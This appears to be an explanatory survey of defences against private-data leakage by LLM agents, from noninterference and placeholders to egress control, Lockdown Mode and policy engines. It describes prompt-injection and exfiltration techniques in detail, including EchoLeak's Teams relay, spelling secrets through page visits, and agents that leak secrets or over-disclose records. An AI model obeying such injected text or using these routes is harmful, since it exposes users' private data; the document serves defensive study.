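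2. The tools for reading mail, reading files and sending mail do only what their descriptions state. The sending tool delivers exactly the text that passed the check, to exactly the addresses that passed.
3. The company directory links every address to the right person and lists the members of every group.
4. Every mail and file that contains the figures has a label naming Alex and Priya as its only readers.
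5. The provider may process the figures but does not pass them on.
6. Each task starts with an empty context, and the assistant keeps no notes between tasks.
7. An observer sees the content and order of the messages they receive, but not their timing.

This version is strict enough to give noninterference for Marco, meaning that he sees the same messages whatever the figures are. Before the figures enter the context, the model's outputs cannot depend on them, and after that, nothing the model produces reaches him.

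The argument has a gap if the mail tool can search message text. The assistant could search for "4,180,000", find nothing, and tell Marco so. Marco would then learn that the figures do not include that number, even though they never entered the context. The developer can close the gap by treating a search result as confidential whenever the search covered confidential mail, even if it found nothing.

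This rule is so strict that it would block even the reply about the planning meeting, because the inbox tool returns Priya's mail together with Marco's. The developer could have the tool fetch only Marco's message. The statement could also include an exception for text that Priya has approved for a named recipient, but noninterference would no longer hold for that text.

### What no such guarantee covers

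An enforcement layer applies its policy and labels even when they are wrong. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that controls 24 people's access to 105 synthetic documents, most of them clinical. With labels written by hand, the program made the correct decision under the policy for all 2,520 combinations of person and document. When language models wrote the labels, it allowed access in 9 to 64 combinations that the policy prohibited, depending on the model and settings. The models reproduced the exact list of permitted roles on only 23% to 80% of the documents. One person's labels served as the standard, so some mismatches may be reasonable disagreements. But labelling the same documents five times with the same request also changed 13 to 124 access decisions, and that result does not depend on the standard.

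Poor judgement among permitted actions is also outside the guarantee. In one test of *Trident* on 909 attacks, the single success was an injection that asked the agent to visit a web page. The policy allowed any task to do that, so the guarantee held and the attacker still got what they wanted. Qu and colleagues propose a property that would cover judgement:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

J is the agent's decision on request q after reading data d, and δ is an addition to the data that should not change it, such as a sentence of self-praise in a paper under review. The formula compares two runs, as noninterference does. But an enforcement layer cannot apply it without knowing which additions are irrelevant, and deciding which ones are is part of the judgement the agent was asked to make.

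The guarantee also does not cover false content in an answer to the user, such as a slanted summary of Marco's mail. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL explicitly excludes this harm from its goals.

Side channels reveal information through something the statement does not count as output, such as timing. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact text of one reply, and an injection tells the agent to send a secret instead. If the secret differs from the approved text, the monitor blocks it and the reply goes out at its planned step. If the two match, the monitor allows the injected call, and the message goes out one step earlier. The attacker receives the same message either way, but its timing reveals whether the secret matched. Shared model servers create another timing channel, because they reuse work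 done for earlier requests that began with the same text. A fast response can reveal what someone else has sent. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence that delays such responses so that they look like new work.

A developer can bring some of these channels inside the guarantee by including timing in the definition of the observer's view, but the system then has to control timing too. No version of the guarantee covers what an authorised reader does later, so it is not violated if Alex reads the figures and forwards them to Marco by hand.

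### Why appropriateness resists fixed rules

The guarantee concerns the written policy, but Priya cares whether a disclosure is appropriate. In Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, that depends on the norms of the setting where the information flows. A program can record the five features the theory uses to describe a flow, but those features do not include the norm for judging whether the flow is appropriate. Thornton and colleagues stress that formal versions of the theory take the norm as an input. Their example is HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which may limit who can see a clinical record without settling which nurse in a clinic should see a particular patient's record.

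Norms also depend on facts that the pipeline may not have. Passing Priya's figures to Marco is a breach on Monday but harmless on Tuesday if the company publishes them overnight. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about actions. An instruction to delete a file can be routine maintenance or sabotage, depending on who gave it and why. The framework distinguishes the two with functions that identify, for example, which input caused an action, but the paper presents these functions as ideals that may have no perfect implementation.

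Software can still enforce part of a norm once someone has written it down. Thornton and colleagues encode recipients as permitted roles, such as doctor, and for sensitive records also require a recorded relationship with the patient. Rules can encode purposes too. Lahjouji and Colaco describe purpose-based access control, which checks each use of data against the purpose for which an organisation collected it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate for arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request. A rule could let the address go to the courier's tool and refuse it to the support tool. The purpose has to come from a trusted part of the pipeline, such as the task Alex selected, because a deceived model could claim any purpose that would get the data released.

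These rules are still approximations. Thornton and colleagues record the condition of sharing in each label, but their program does not test it separately and instead uses roles and relationships as a proxy. Leaving the rest to a model is risky. When they gave models 214 cases based on HIPAA court decisions, the most accurate model agreed with the courts 87.8% of the time but would have permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. Twenty cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show that a model can be accurate overall and still often be wrong about the disclosures that matter most.

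## Keeping private data out of the model's context

Once Priya's figures enter the context of Alex's assistant, the guarantee takes effect and blocks even a reply about the planning meeting. If the figures never enter, the assistant can write to Marco freely and cannot leak them.

Keeping private data out of the context also protects it from the company that hosts the model, which receives everything in the context. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, note that the host may retain, log or cache the text, and that some consumer services train on it unless the user opts out. In 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Many agents also reach the model through a router, a service that forwards requests to one or more model companies. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the router holds every prompt, response and tool result in readable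 form while it handles a request. A check on outgoing mail doesn't protect the data from the host or the router, because both receive it before the model proposes any mail.

The table ranks five ways of withholding data, starting with the strongest. The guarantees assume that the software doing the withholding works.

| Method | What the model receives | What holds whatever the model outputs | Main gap |
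|---|---|---|---|
| Never fetch the data | Nothing | The model cannot reveal the data | Another tool may reach the same data |
| Keep credentials in a separate process | The name of a connection | The model cannot reveal the key | The model can still use the key's powers |
| Swap values for placeholders | A stand-in such as FIGURE_1 | The model cannot work out a replaced value from its stand-in | The software may miss some values |
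| Answer yes or no | One bit per answer | k answers separate at most 2ᵏ values | Answers add up |
| Filter with another model | Whatever the filter lets through | Nothing about which data gets through | The filter has an error rate |

### Leaving the data where it is

To answer Marco's question, the orchestrator can fetch only his message and Alex's calendar, and give the model no tool for searching the inbox. The pipeline then satisfies noninterference for Marco, but only if a trusted part of it chooses what to fetch, for example based on which message Alex clicked. The remaining tools must also not expose the figures, which could happen if Priya had pasted them into a calendar entry.

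Telling the agent to leave the figures alone is a much weaker protection. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes between the sources an agent is authorised to use and those it can reach. In its experiments, a user gave a web agent a short summary for filling in a form, but the agent could also reach more sensitive records. The form contained no injected instructions, but it asked for one item that the summary lacked, and its help text suggested that extra details would be useful. The forms covered job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical intake.

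Many agents searched for the missing item and then submitted other information they had found. In successful runs across three agent frameworks, agents disclosed an average of 38.6% of the available details about other people, such as relatives and fellow travellers. Over-disclosure about the user averaged 36.2% on a score that combines how many kinds of information the agent submitted with how sensitive they were.

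Cheong and colleagues also tried telling the agents which sources and fields were off limits. The share of runs that finished the task without unauthorised disclosure rose from 10.3% to 23.3%, but fewer than a third of runs now finished the task. On the medical form, the agents submitted nothing unauthorised but still opened sensitive records, so those records entered the context.

A check just before submission worked better. A second model cleared any optional field whose content did not come from the user's summary. Over-disclosure fell from 32.4% to 1.2% and disclosure about other people from 43.9% to 1.4%, with task success unchanged at 65%. However, the check does not stop the agent from reading the records, and it always lets through required fields, which the website's operator chooses. The hostile forms in the experiment had the same required fields as the honest ones, so the results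 do not show what would happen if a site made a sensitive field required.

A stronger safeguard is to run the agent under an account that cannot open the other records. For a product return, the shop would have to offer a login limited to one order.

### Credentials in a separate process

An API key, a secret string that identifies a program to an online service, is easy to withhold because the model can work without it in context, as long as the service accepts the model's request.

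*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs each agent as a group of containers, each isolated with its own files and processes. One container runs the process that drives the model, and others run the tools. The platform places each secret only in the container that needs it, usually a tool's. Each agent also has its own network identity and can reach only the services that a policy permits. *Agyn* compares the platform's features with those of its competitors but reports no attacks against it.

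Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested such a separation in a product made by their employer, Corvic. The agent names a connection, such as GitHub, and software outside its sandbox adds the key to requests bound for that service's address. A request to GitHub from inside the sandbox succeeded, even though the researchers found no key in the program's settings, in 12 common file locations or in the request their code had prepared. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive did not get the key. All 16 probes gave the expected security result, but the study is small and did not test redirects, which send a request to a different address.

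Even with this separation, a tool that holds a key can print it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes 73.5% of the vulnerabilities it found in third-party agent add-ons to debug logging. A developer leaves in a diagnostic message that prints the key, and the agent framework adds the program's output to the context. The orchestrator therefore also needs to remove known keys from tool results.

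The agent can also misuse a key it cannot see. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare agents that keeps all keys in a proxy beside each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent cannot get the keys but can still send any request the proxy permits, so the proxy also restricts destinations, request rates and message sizes. Hiding Alex's mail password would stop Marco from logging in as Alex next week, but it would not stop the assistant from mailing him the figures today.

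Developers can limit that damage by giving each key fewer permissions. Anthropic considers this insufficient on its own because it assumes limits on what a model can do with a restricted key, and models keep improving. Anthropic's system keeps the keys for custom tools in a vault outside the sandbox where model-written code runs.

### Placeholders for values

An agent sometimes has to move a value that the model doesn't need to see. Suppose Alex asks the assistant to copy Priya's revenue figure into a planning spreadsheet that only the two of them can open. The orchestrator replaces the number with FIGURE_1 before the text reaches the model and keeps the real number in a local table. When the model calls the spreadsheet tool with FIGURE_1, the orchestrator substitutes the real number. If the tool's reply repeats the number, the orchestrator replaces it with FIGURE_1 again.

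Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, tested this loop on questions about hospital records. The agent wrote database queries using earlier examples that contained patient identifiers. With no defence, it sent at least one protected value to the model's host in 78.5% of trials. Placeholders reduced this rate to 1.0% with one remote model and 0.5% with another. The software had to restore the original values because the database cannot look up a patient by a placeholder such as h7. With a DeepSeek model, the agent answered 84.2% of questions correctly when the software restored the values and 4.8% when it did not.

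The form of the placeholder also affects how well the model does its task. When Li and colleagues replaced whole fields instead of only the identifiers inside them, correct answers fell to 52.3% because this hid how the example queries worked. Xia and Park tested four models on 200 workflow tasks. Each model completed 2.5% of the tasks when a generic label replaced each private value, but between 89.5% and 100% when file paths kept their general shape and fake passwords had the format of real ones.

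Even if the software replaces every copy of a value, the model can still see how many values of each type there are and where the same one recurs. Finding every copy is harder, because although a program can reliably replace a salary column in a payroll table, it must first recognise a salary mentioned in an email. In a second test by Li and colleagues, on shopping records, a local model chose what to replace, and data still leaked in 7.1% or 12.0% of trials, depending on the remote model. Without hints about the records' layout, the 7.1% rate rose to 89.1%. These rates count only exact or nearly exact copies, so they exclude anything the model's host could infer from the surrounding text. Xia and Park's software caught all 852 credentials they had planted, but they describe its detection as best-effort.

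Restoring values can also leak them. If the assistant writes "Revenue was FIGURE_1" to Marco and the orchestrator fills in the number, Marco receives the figure even though the model never saw it. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes software that restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the local table and passes a consistency check, so a model cannot obtain a value by inventing or altering a placeholder. FIGURE_1 would still pass because it is a genuine placeholder, so the orchestrator must also check that everyone who will receive the restored text is allowed to read the value.

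### Yes-or-no answers

An agent may be able to do its task with a fact about a value instead of the value itself. For example, it might route an expense claim based only on whether the amount is at least 500. A trusted program can make the comparison and return yes or no.

Each answer reveals at most one bit, but the bits add up if the agent can choose the threshold. Suppose the amount is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, which gives 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities. Each question about the midpoint of the remaining range halves them, so ten questions identify the amount. If the amount is 700, the questions go as follows.

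| Is the amount at least … | Answer | Amounts still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 512? | Yes | 512 to 1,023 |
| 768? | No | 512 to 767 |
| 640? | Yes | 640 to 767 |
| 704? | No | 640 to 703 |
| 672? | Yes | 672 to 703 |
| 688? | Yes | 688 to 703 |
| 696? | Yes | 696 to 703 |
| 700? | Yes | 700 to 703 |
| 702? | No | 700 to 701 |
| 701? | No | 700 |

The developer has to fix the thresholds in advance as well as limit the number of questions. If askers can choose the thresholds, someone who already suspects that the amount is 700 can confirm it with two questions, by asking whether it is at least 700 and whether it is at least 701. With m fixed thresholds, all the answers together can only place the amount in one of m + 1 ranges. If 500 is the only threshold, for example, asking again about the same amount reveals nothing new. Any limit on the number of questions has to cover all sessions and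 agents, since several askers can pool their answers.

### Proofs between agents

The receiver also needs a reason to believe an answer that comes from another agent. An agent reporting that an order is within the client's limit may have misread the order or followed an injected instruction. A zero-knowledge proof lets a program show that a statement about a hidden value is true without revealing anything else about the value.

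*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) presents a system for exchanging such proofs. In its main example, a trading agent must show a risk agent that a client's order does not exceed $10 million. The risk agent does not need to know the exact amount, which is $7.35 million.

1. The policy team publishes and signs the rule, including the limit.
2. A gateway, which contains no language model, issues a random number for this request. The proof will incorporate that number and the order's reference, so nobody can reuse it for another order.
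3. A program beside the order data reads the amount v and computes a commitment, C = vG + rH. G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group, and r is a random number that the program keeps secret. C reveals nothing about v, but the program cannot later pass it off as a commitment to a different amount.
4. The program proves that v and limit − v are both at least 0 and less than 2³², counting in cents. The gateway can compute a commitment to limit − v from C without knowing v. If the order were over the limit, limit − v would be negative, and in this arithmetic a negative number wraps round to an enormous one outside the allowed range.
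5. The gateway checks the proof and records the result.

The risk agent receives the commitment, a reference to the audit record, and one bit indicating that the order is within the limit. Producing a proof took about 6 milliseconds, and checking it took about 1 millisecond.

The proof is convincing because the system is sound, meaning that even a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of producing a proof of a false statement that the gateway accepts. This guarantee is independent of the trading agent's model and holds even if an attacker fully controls it. It relies on correct code and on a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. Gopalakrishna also tried 2,000 random forgeries, all of which failed, but presents them only as a check on the code.

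The proof covers only the amount the trading agent commits to, so it is valid even if the agent commits to $7.35 million when the order record lists $12.5 million. To prevent this mismatch, Gopalakrishna prefers to run the proving program beside the system that holds the record and have that system sign the commitment. Another design uses secure hardware to certify which program read the value, though Gopalakrishna has tested it only with a simulated certifying authority. Neither remedy shows that the record itself is correct, so if a clerk entered the wrong amount, the proof will cover that wrong amount.

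In this system, only the policy team can define rules, because, Gopalakrishna argues, a compromised agent could otherwise register a limit so high that every order passes. This also stops an agent from searching for the amount by choosing its own thresholds, although each change to the limit adds another threshold. The number and timing of the checks remain visible, so a burst of checks can reveal that a client is trading.

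### Filtering by another model

Emails and screens mix private data with information the task needs, and often a fixed list of fields can't separate the two. Developers can have another model decide what to pass on, but they can then only measure how often it protects the data, not guarantee that it will.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian et al., 2024) introduced an early design of this kind. One model reads the user's task and personal data and selects the data the task requires. A second model talks to the outsider and sees only that selection. The outsider cannot influence the selection because it happens before the outsider says anything. The second model can therefore reveal only the selected data, even if the outsider fully deceives it.

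The researchers tested the design with invented personal profiles and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. In the attack, the outsider made up a reason for needing private details, such as an alien invasion. Without an attack, an ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra, an older Google model, withheld 94% of the information it should have protected. Under attack, it withheld only 45%, while the two-model design withheld 97%. However, the two-model design shared only 87% of the information the task needed, compared with 98% for the ordinary agent. It also protected less when the first model knew only the general area of the task, such as health, and not the specific appointment. On a larger set of tasks with no attack, this reduced the share of private information withheld from 96.8% to 68.6%.

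The design assumes that the user's data contains no text from an attacker. Alex's inbox breaks that assumption because it includes Marco's mail, which the first model would read. The developer could show that model only senders and dates, or choose the messages with a fixed rule.

*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a screen. Such an agent often receives a structured list of every button, heading and piece of text on display, including items unrelated to the task. For example, a notification may show a login code while the agent is answering an email. MINIM runs on the user's device and scores each element from 0 to 10 for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it. A fixed rule then removes elements with a need score below 1, masks the remaining ones with a sensitivity score of 5 or more, and keeps the rest.

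On 662 test cases, MINIM reduced leakage to 10.1% of what the full screen would have revealed. Leakage here counts only material irrelevant to the task, weighted by sensitivity and length. MINIM kept 94.9% of the elements that mattered to the task. Seven general-purpose language models, asked to produce the same scores, left between 19.4% and 31.2% of the leakage, and the largest model did worst. Yu and colleagues measured whether the necessary elements survived, but not whether an agent then finished the task. Their design does not address prompt injection or the information that builds up over many steps.

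*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) filters later, after the model has written a tool call. If a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, the model may send the weather service the full name and address of a cancer hospital. ToolMinimize rewrites the location as "New York, NY". It mostly uses pattern rules and each tool's description of its inputs, and can optionally use a language model. On 20 everyday tasks, three older models put unnecessary private data in 81% to 88% of their tool calls, and in 36% to 76% even when told to avoid it.

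In a test on 307 tool calls, ToolMinimize reduced a score for unnecessary exposure by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. That score counts only the private data that ToolMinimize detects, and anything it misses goes through unchanged. Its default rules found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a name-recognition program raised this to 73.9%. Rewriting can also break a task. In 20 complete runs against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results and four failed because ToolMinimize had removed an address that a map search needed.

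ToolMinimize limits what the weather service receives, but it does not keep anything out of the model's context. The company hosting the model has already received the hospital's name by the time ToolMinimize removes it.

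## Closing the routes by which data can leave

Some tasks need private data in the context. If Alex asks for a summary of Priya's figures, the model has to read them, and placeholders or yes-or-no answers are not enough. The figures are still safe from Marco if none of the model's output can reach him or anyone else who is not allowed to see them. To ensure this, the developer has to find and close every route by which data can leave the pipeline.

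### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out.

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have access to private data, to read untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and to have a channel that can send the data to the attacker. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails, whatever the model outputs.

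Removing the assistant's access to private data or its ability to send data out also prevents leaks that involve no attacker. Removing only the untrusted text leaves those leaks possible, because the assistant can still put too much in a reply to Marco.

One tool can supply more than one leg, which makes the combination easy to miss. Alex's inbox holds both Priya's figures and Marco's mail, so adding a tool that sends mail supplies the third leg. Willison describes a GitHub connector that supplied all three by itself, because it could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

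Willison considers the agent's ability to send data out the easiest leg to restrict without making the agent much less useful. Vendors seem to agree. He has collected dozens of flaws, and vendors fixed almost all of them by closing the routes by which data could leave. But a user who combines tools from several vendors has no single vendor to do this for the whole set.

### Listing the exits

A list of the agent's tools does not cover every route by which data can leave, because the program that displays the answer can also send data out. Microsoft (2025) describes how this works with images. The model writes an image address that points to an attacker's server and contains private data. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the data to that server, without a click from the user or a tool call by the agent.

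| Exit | How data leaves | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded image | The display program requests an address the model wrote | Load no outside images |
| Rendered link | The user clicks, or a chat app fetches a preview | Remove links the model composed and turn off previews |
| Search query | The search service receives the text of the query | Search a local index |
| Web page or file download | The site receives the requested address | Use stored copies and files the user uploads |
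| Shared document or ticket | Everyone with access can read what the agent writes | Write only where every reader may see the data |
| Code the agent runs | The program opens its own connection | Give it no network, including name lookups |
| Message | The recipient reads it | Remove the sending tool |

Demonstrated attacks have used most of these exits. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a researcher's September 2025 demonstration that the agent in Notion, a note-taking product, could leak customer data through its web search. The security firm PromptArmor found that link previews in apps such as Telegram and Slack let a link leak data as soon as the agent replies, without a click. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an attack that posted private email as a public comment on GitHub. It also lists name lookups, which computers use to find the server behind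 a domain name. An attacker who runs the domain can read data placed in the name, and many network filters that block web traffic let these lookups through.

Even an isolated environment may have an exit its designers did not know about. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported a path to the internet from the environment where ChatGPT runs code, which was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

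The list also has to cover what happens later to anything the agent writes. Even a message to the agent's own user, who is already allowed to read the data, can leak it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, and Willison describes how such an email could contain external images, so that opening it sent data to an attacker. If Alex's assistant is allowed to email Alex, his mail program needs the same image rule as the chat window.

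A useful test for each item is whether an outsider could tell one model output from another by anything that reaches them. Microsoft points out that whether the model calls a tool can reveal one bit to an attacker who can observe the effect. The choice between the Thursday and Friday replies leaked information in the same way.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found a flaw, named EchoLeak and catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, that let an outsider extract data from Copilot by sending the employee one email. The attack worked without a click once the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to read the email.

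*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how data could leave Microsoft Copilot through images that loaded automatically in its answers. Copilot could not send email on its own, so a review of its sending tools would have missed this route. Microsoft had restricted image loading to a list of approved domains, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web addresses on request and could therefore relay data to a server that was not on the list.

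Microsoft patched its own servers in May 2025, a month before the flaw became public, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips embedded images and one style of link from incoming outside content. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

Copilot also had a classifier for injected instructions and a filter for links, but the attack got past both. Either might have stopped a less carefully written email. Only blocking all outside images, including relayed ones, would have closed this route whatever the email said.

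### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a ChatGPT setting, Lockdown Mode, that closes routes by which data can leave. It turns features off by fixed rules, so it does not depend on a model recognising an attack. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting on 13 February for the enterprise, education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

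| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images in replies | ChatGPT may not show them and cannot fetch any from the web; uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep research, which compiles reports from many web sources | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | Users cannot let code written there use the network |
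| File downloads for analysis | Off; files the user uploads still work |

Ordinary browsing can let data leave because the website receives every address the agent requests. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads copies of pages that OpenAI already holds, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An injected instruction can still make the model ask for a particular page, but the page's owner never learns of the request.

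Outside Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT makes live requests but checks the address first. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT may fetch these addresses automatically, because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's data. It treats any other address as unverified, and either tries a different site or warns the user before opening it.

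The choice of address can still carry data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that an attacker whose blog has 36 indexed pages could assign one to each letter and digit. The agent would then spell out a secret by visiting the page for each character in turn. Priya's revenue of 4,180,000 would take seven visits. With 3,000 pages it would take two, because two visits can encode nine million different values. Refusing to fetch the same page twice in a session would hinder the 36-page version, since the figure contains four zeros, but each new visit would still reveal something. Using stored copies removes this channel because the attacker's server receives no visits.

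#### Which apps stay available

Apps connect ChatGPT to services such as a mailbox or a file store. For companies that manage their own workspace, Lockdown Mode does not switch every app off. Administrators choose the apps and the individual actions, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page sorts these by risk:

- **High risk, not recommended:** any action in an app the company does not trust, and any write action in a trusted app when an attacker might see the result.
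- **Medium risk, use with caution:** reading from a trusted app, searching an index that administrators manage, and write actions whose results only trusted people can see.

No category is low risk. Reading from a trusted app changes nothing an attacker could observe, but it brings private data into the context, and from there it could leak through any remaining exit. Under this advice, an administrator could let Alex's assistant read his mail and calendar. Letting it write to Marco would be high risk, so Alex would have to send the reply himself.

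#### What it leaves open

OpenAI states that Lockdown Mode does not stop injected instructions from reaching the model. Uploaded files and stored pages can contain such instructions, which can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI also does not guarantee that the setting prevents all data from leaving, because data could still leave through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The setting does not cover network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

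Users of personal accounts can also turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat. The mode does not change ChatGPT's memory, which carries information between conversations, so something remembered from a locked chat could turn up in an unlocked one, where data has more ways to leave. To keep that information protected across chats, a user would have to turn memory off as well.

#### Changes since June

The rule for apps on personal accounts is now worded less strictly. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* described live access and write actions as blocked. By early December, the help page said that Lockdown Mode blocks them "when those actions conflict with its security protections". OpenAI may have relaxed the rule or only described it more carefully, and the page does not list which actions are still allowed.

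The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that data could leave through ChatGPT's web page previews, which Lockdown Mode did not turn off, until OpenAI closed this route on 18 September. The mode's fixed rules had worked as written, but they were based on an incomplete list of routes.

### Allowing some destinations

Many agents need live access to a few services. A common compromise is a domain allowlist, which names the only internet domains the agent may contact. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends refusing all other traffic by default. It also advises blocking a company's internal addresses unless the agent clearly needs them, because an agent running inside the network can reach systems that outsiders cannot.

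In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared this control with instructions to the model. They asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to send a secret to an outside server. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small and older model, and they tested each defence against 30 attempts.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
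|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Rule in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Rule and markers | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, the defence worked without relying on the model, which tried to leak the secret every time. A current model would probably try far less often. The test's design also guaranteed the 0%, because Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list. The test doesn't measure what happens when the attacker can use a listed domain.

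That has happened repeatedly, and Willison's collection contains several examples:

- **The attacker has an account there.** Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own service. In January 2026 researchers showed that an injected instruction could upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service.
- **The site shows visitors what it receives.** The default list in Antigravity, a Google coding tool, included a site where anyone can create a page that logs incoming requests.
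- **The domain changes hands.** Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data.

An allowed site can also forward the request elsewhere, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. The enforcement layer should therefore check every address in a chain of redirects, although it cannot see a relay inside the allowed service. Restricting the agent to read-only requests does not help much, because the address itself can carry data.

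Anthropic's chat product uses a narrower rule, which lets Claude's page-fetching tool open only exact addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. Until 2026 the page-fetching tool could also open links found on pages it had already fetched. A researcher used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer one letter at a time, and Anthropic removed that permission.

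Scanning the outgoing text does not make an allowed destination safe. When the injected instruction told the agent to split the secret into four pieces, the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 26.3% of runs, down from 96.7%. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) gives the example of a key encoded in the spaces between words, which a scanner for known secrets would miss.

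If the pipeline blocks all outbound traffic, the developer only has to show that nothing gets out. An allowlist also requires the developer to assume that nobody unauthorised can read what arrives at any listed destination, including through logs, other customers' accounts or forwarding. A company's own payroll server may meet that condition, but a public code-hosting site does not. For destinations that don't meet it, the pipeline needs to check each call or track which data the call contains.

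### Whether the protection is worth the lost functions

OpenAI said in February that Lockdown Mode was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people did not need it. In June it expanded the intended users to include anyone willing to give up features temporarily when working with sensitive material. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* judged the trade-off worthwhile for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT, but noted that the mode removes most of what makes the agent and research features useful.

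In *OpenAI Help*, Willison (2026) welcomed the setting because its rules do not rely on a model that an attacker could deceive. He inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to extract data. OpenAI's announcement supports this inference, since the company concedes there that current safeguards do not fully address the risks of some network features.

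The defaults are still a real obstacle to data leaks. OpenAI describes Safe Url as a mechanism that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it. Asking for confirmation is probably weaker protection than blocking. In an Anthropic study that Willison cites, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous permission request during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The study tested commands rather than web addresses, but a person who wants to finish a task has the same reason to approve either.

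Anthropic argues for leaving these routes open and relying on better models and classifiers. In an evaluation it commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its coding agent in auto mode, and an employee suggested that the announcement could have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package presented as a routine part of running tests.

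Closing these routes often removes less functionality from a single-purpose pipeline than from ChatGPT, which has to serve every purpose. An assistant that summarises Priya's figures doesn't need web access, outside images or a sending tool, so removing them loses nothing. It does limit the assistant if it also has to answer Marco. Copilot in Outlook handles that case by drafting the text and leaving the user to approve and send it, though Alex still has to notice if the draft contains the figures.

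## Checking every tool call against a written policy

An assistant that has to answer Marco needs to send mail, so its developer cannot remove the sending tool. The developer can instead write down the conditions under which each tool may run and have ordinary software apply them to every call. This software is called a policy engine, and it does for tool calls what the policy decision point in NIST's zero-trust architecture does for network requests.

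Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such an engine, called AgentCore Policy. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release on 3 March. The agent sends its tool calls to a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, which runs only the calls that the engine allows. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises customers to treat the model as an untrusted actor. It also explains that the rules sit in one place because, although checks in tool code can work, auditors struggle to review rules scattered across dozens of tools.

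### How the engine decides

Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. Each rule either permits or forbids something, and it names a principal (who is asking), an action (which tool), a resource (which gateway) and any further conditions. For every call, the engine works as follows:

1. If any forbid rule matches, it refuses the call.
2. Otherwise, if at least one permit rule matches, it allows the call.
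3. Otherwise, it refuses the call.

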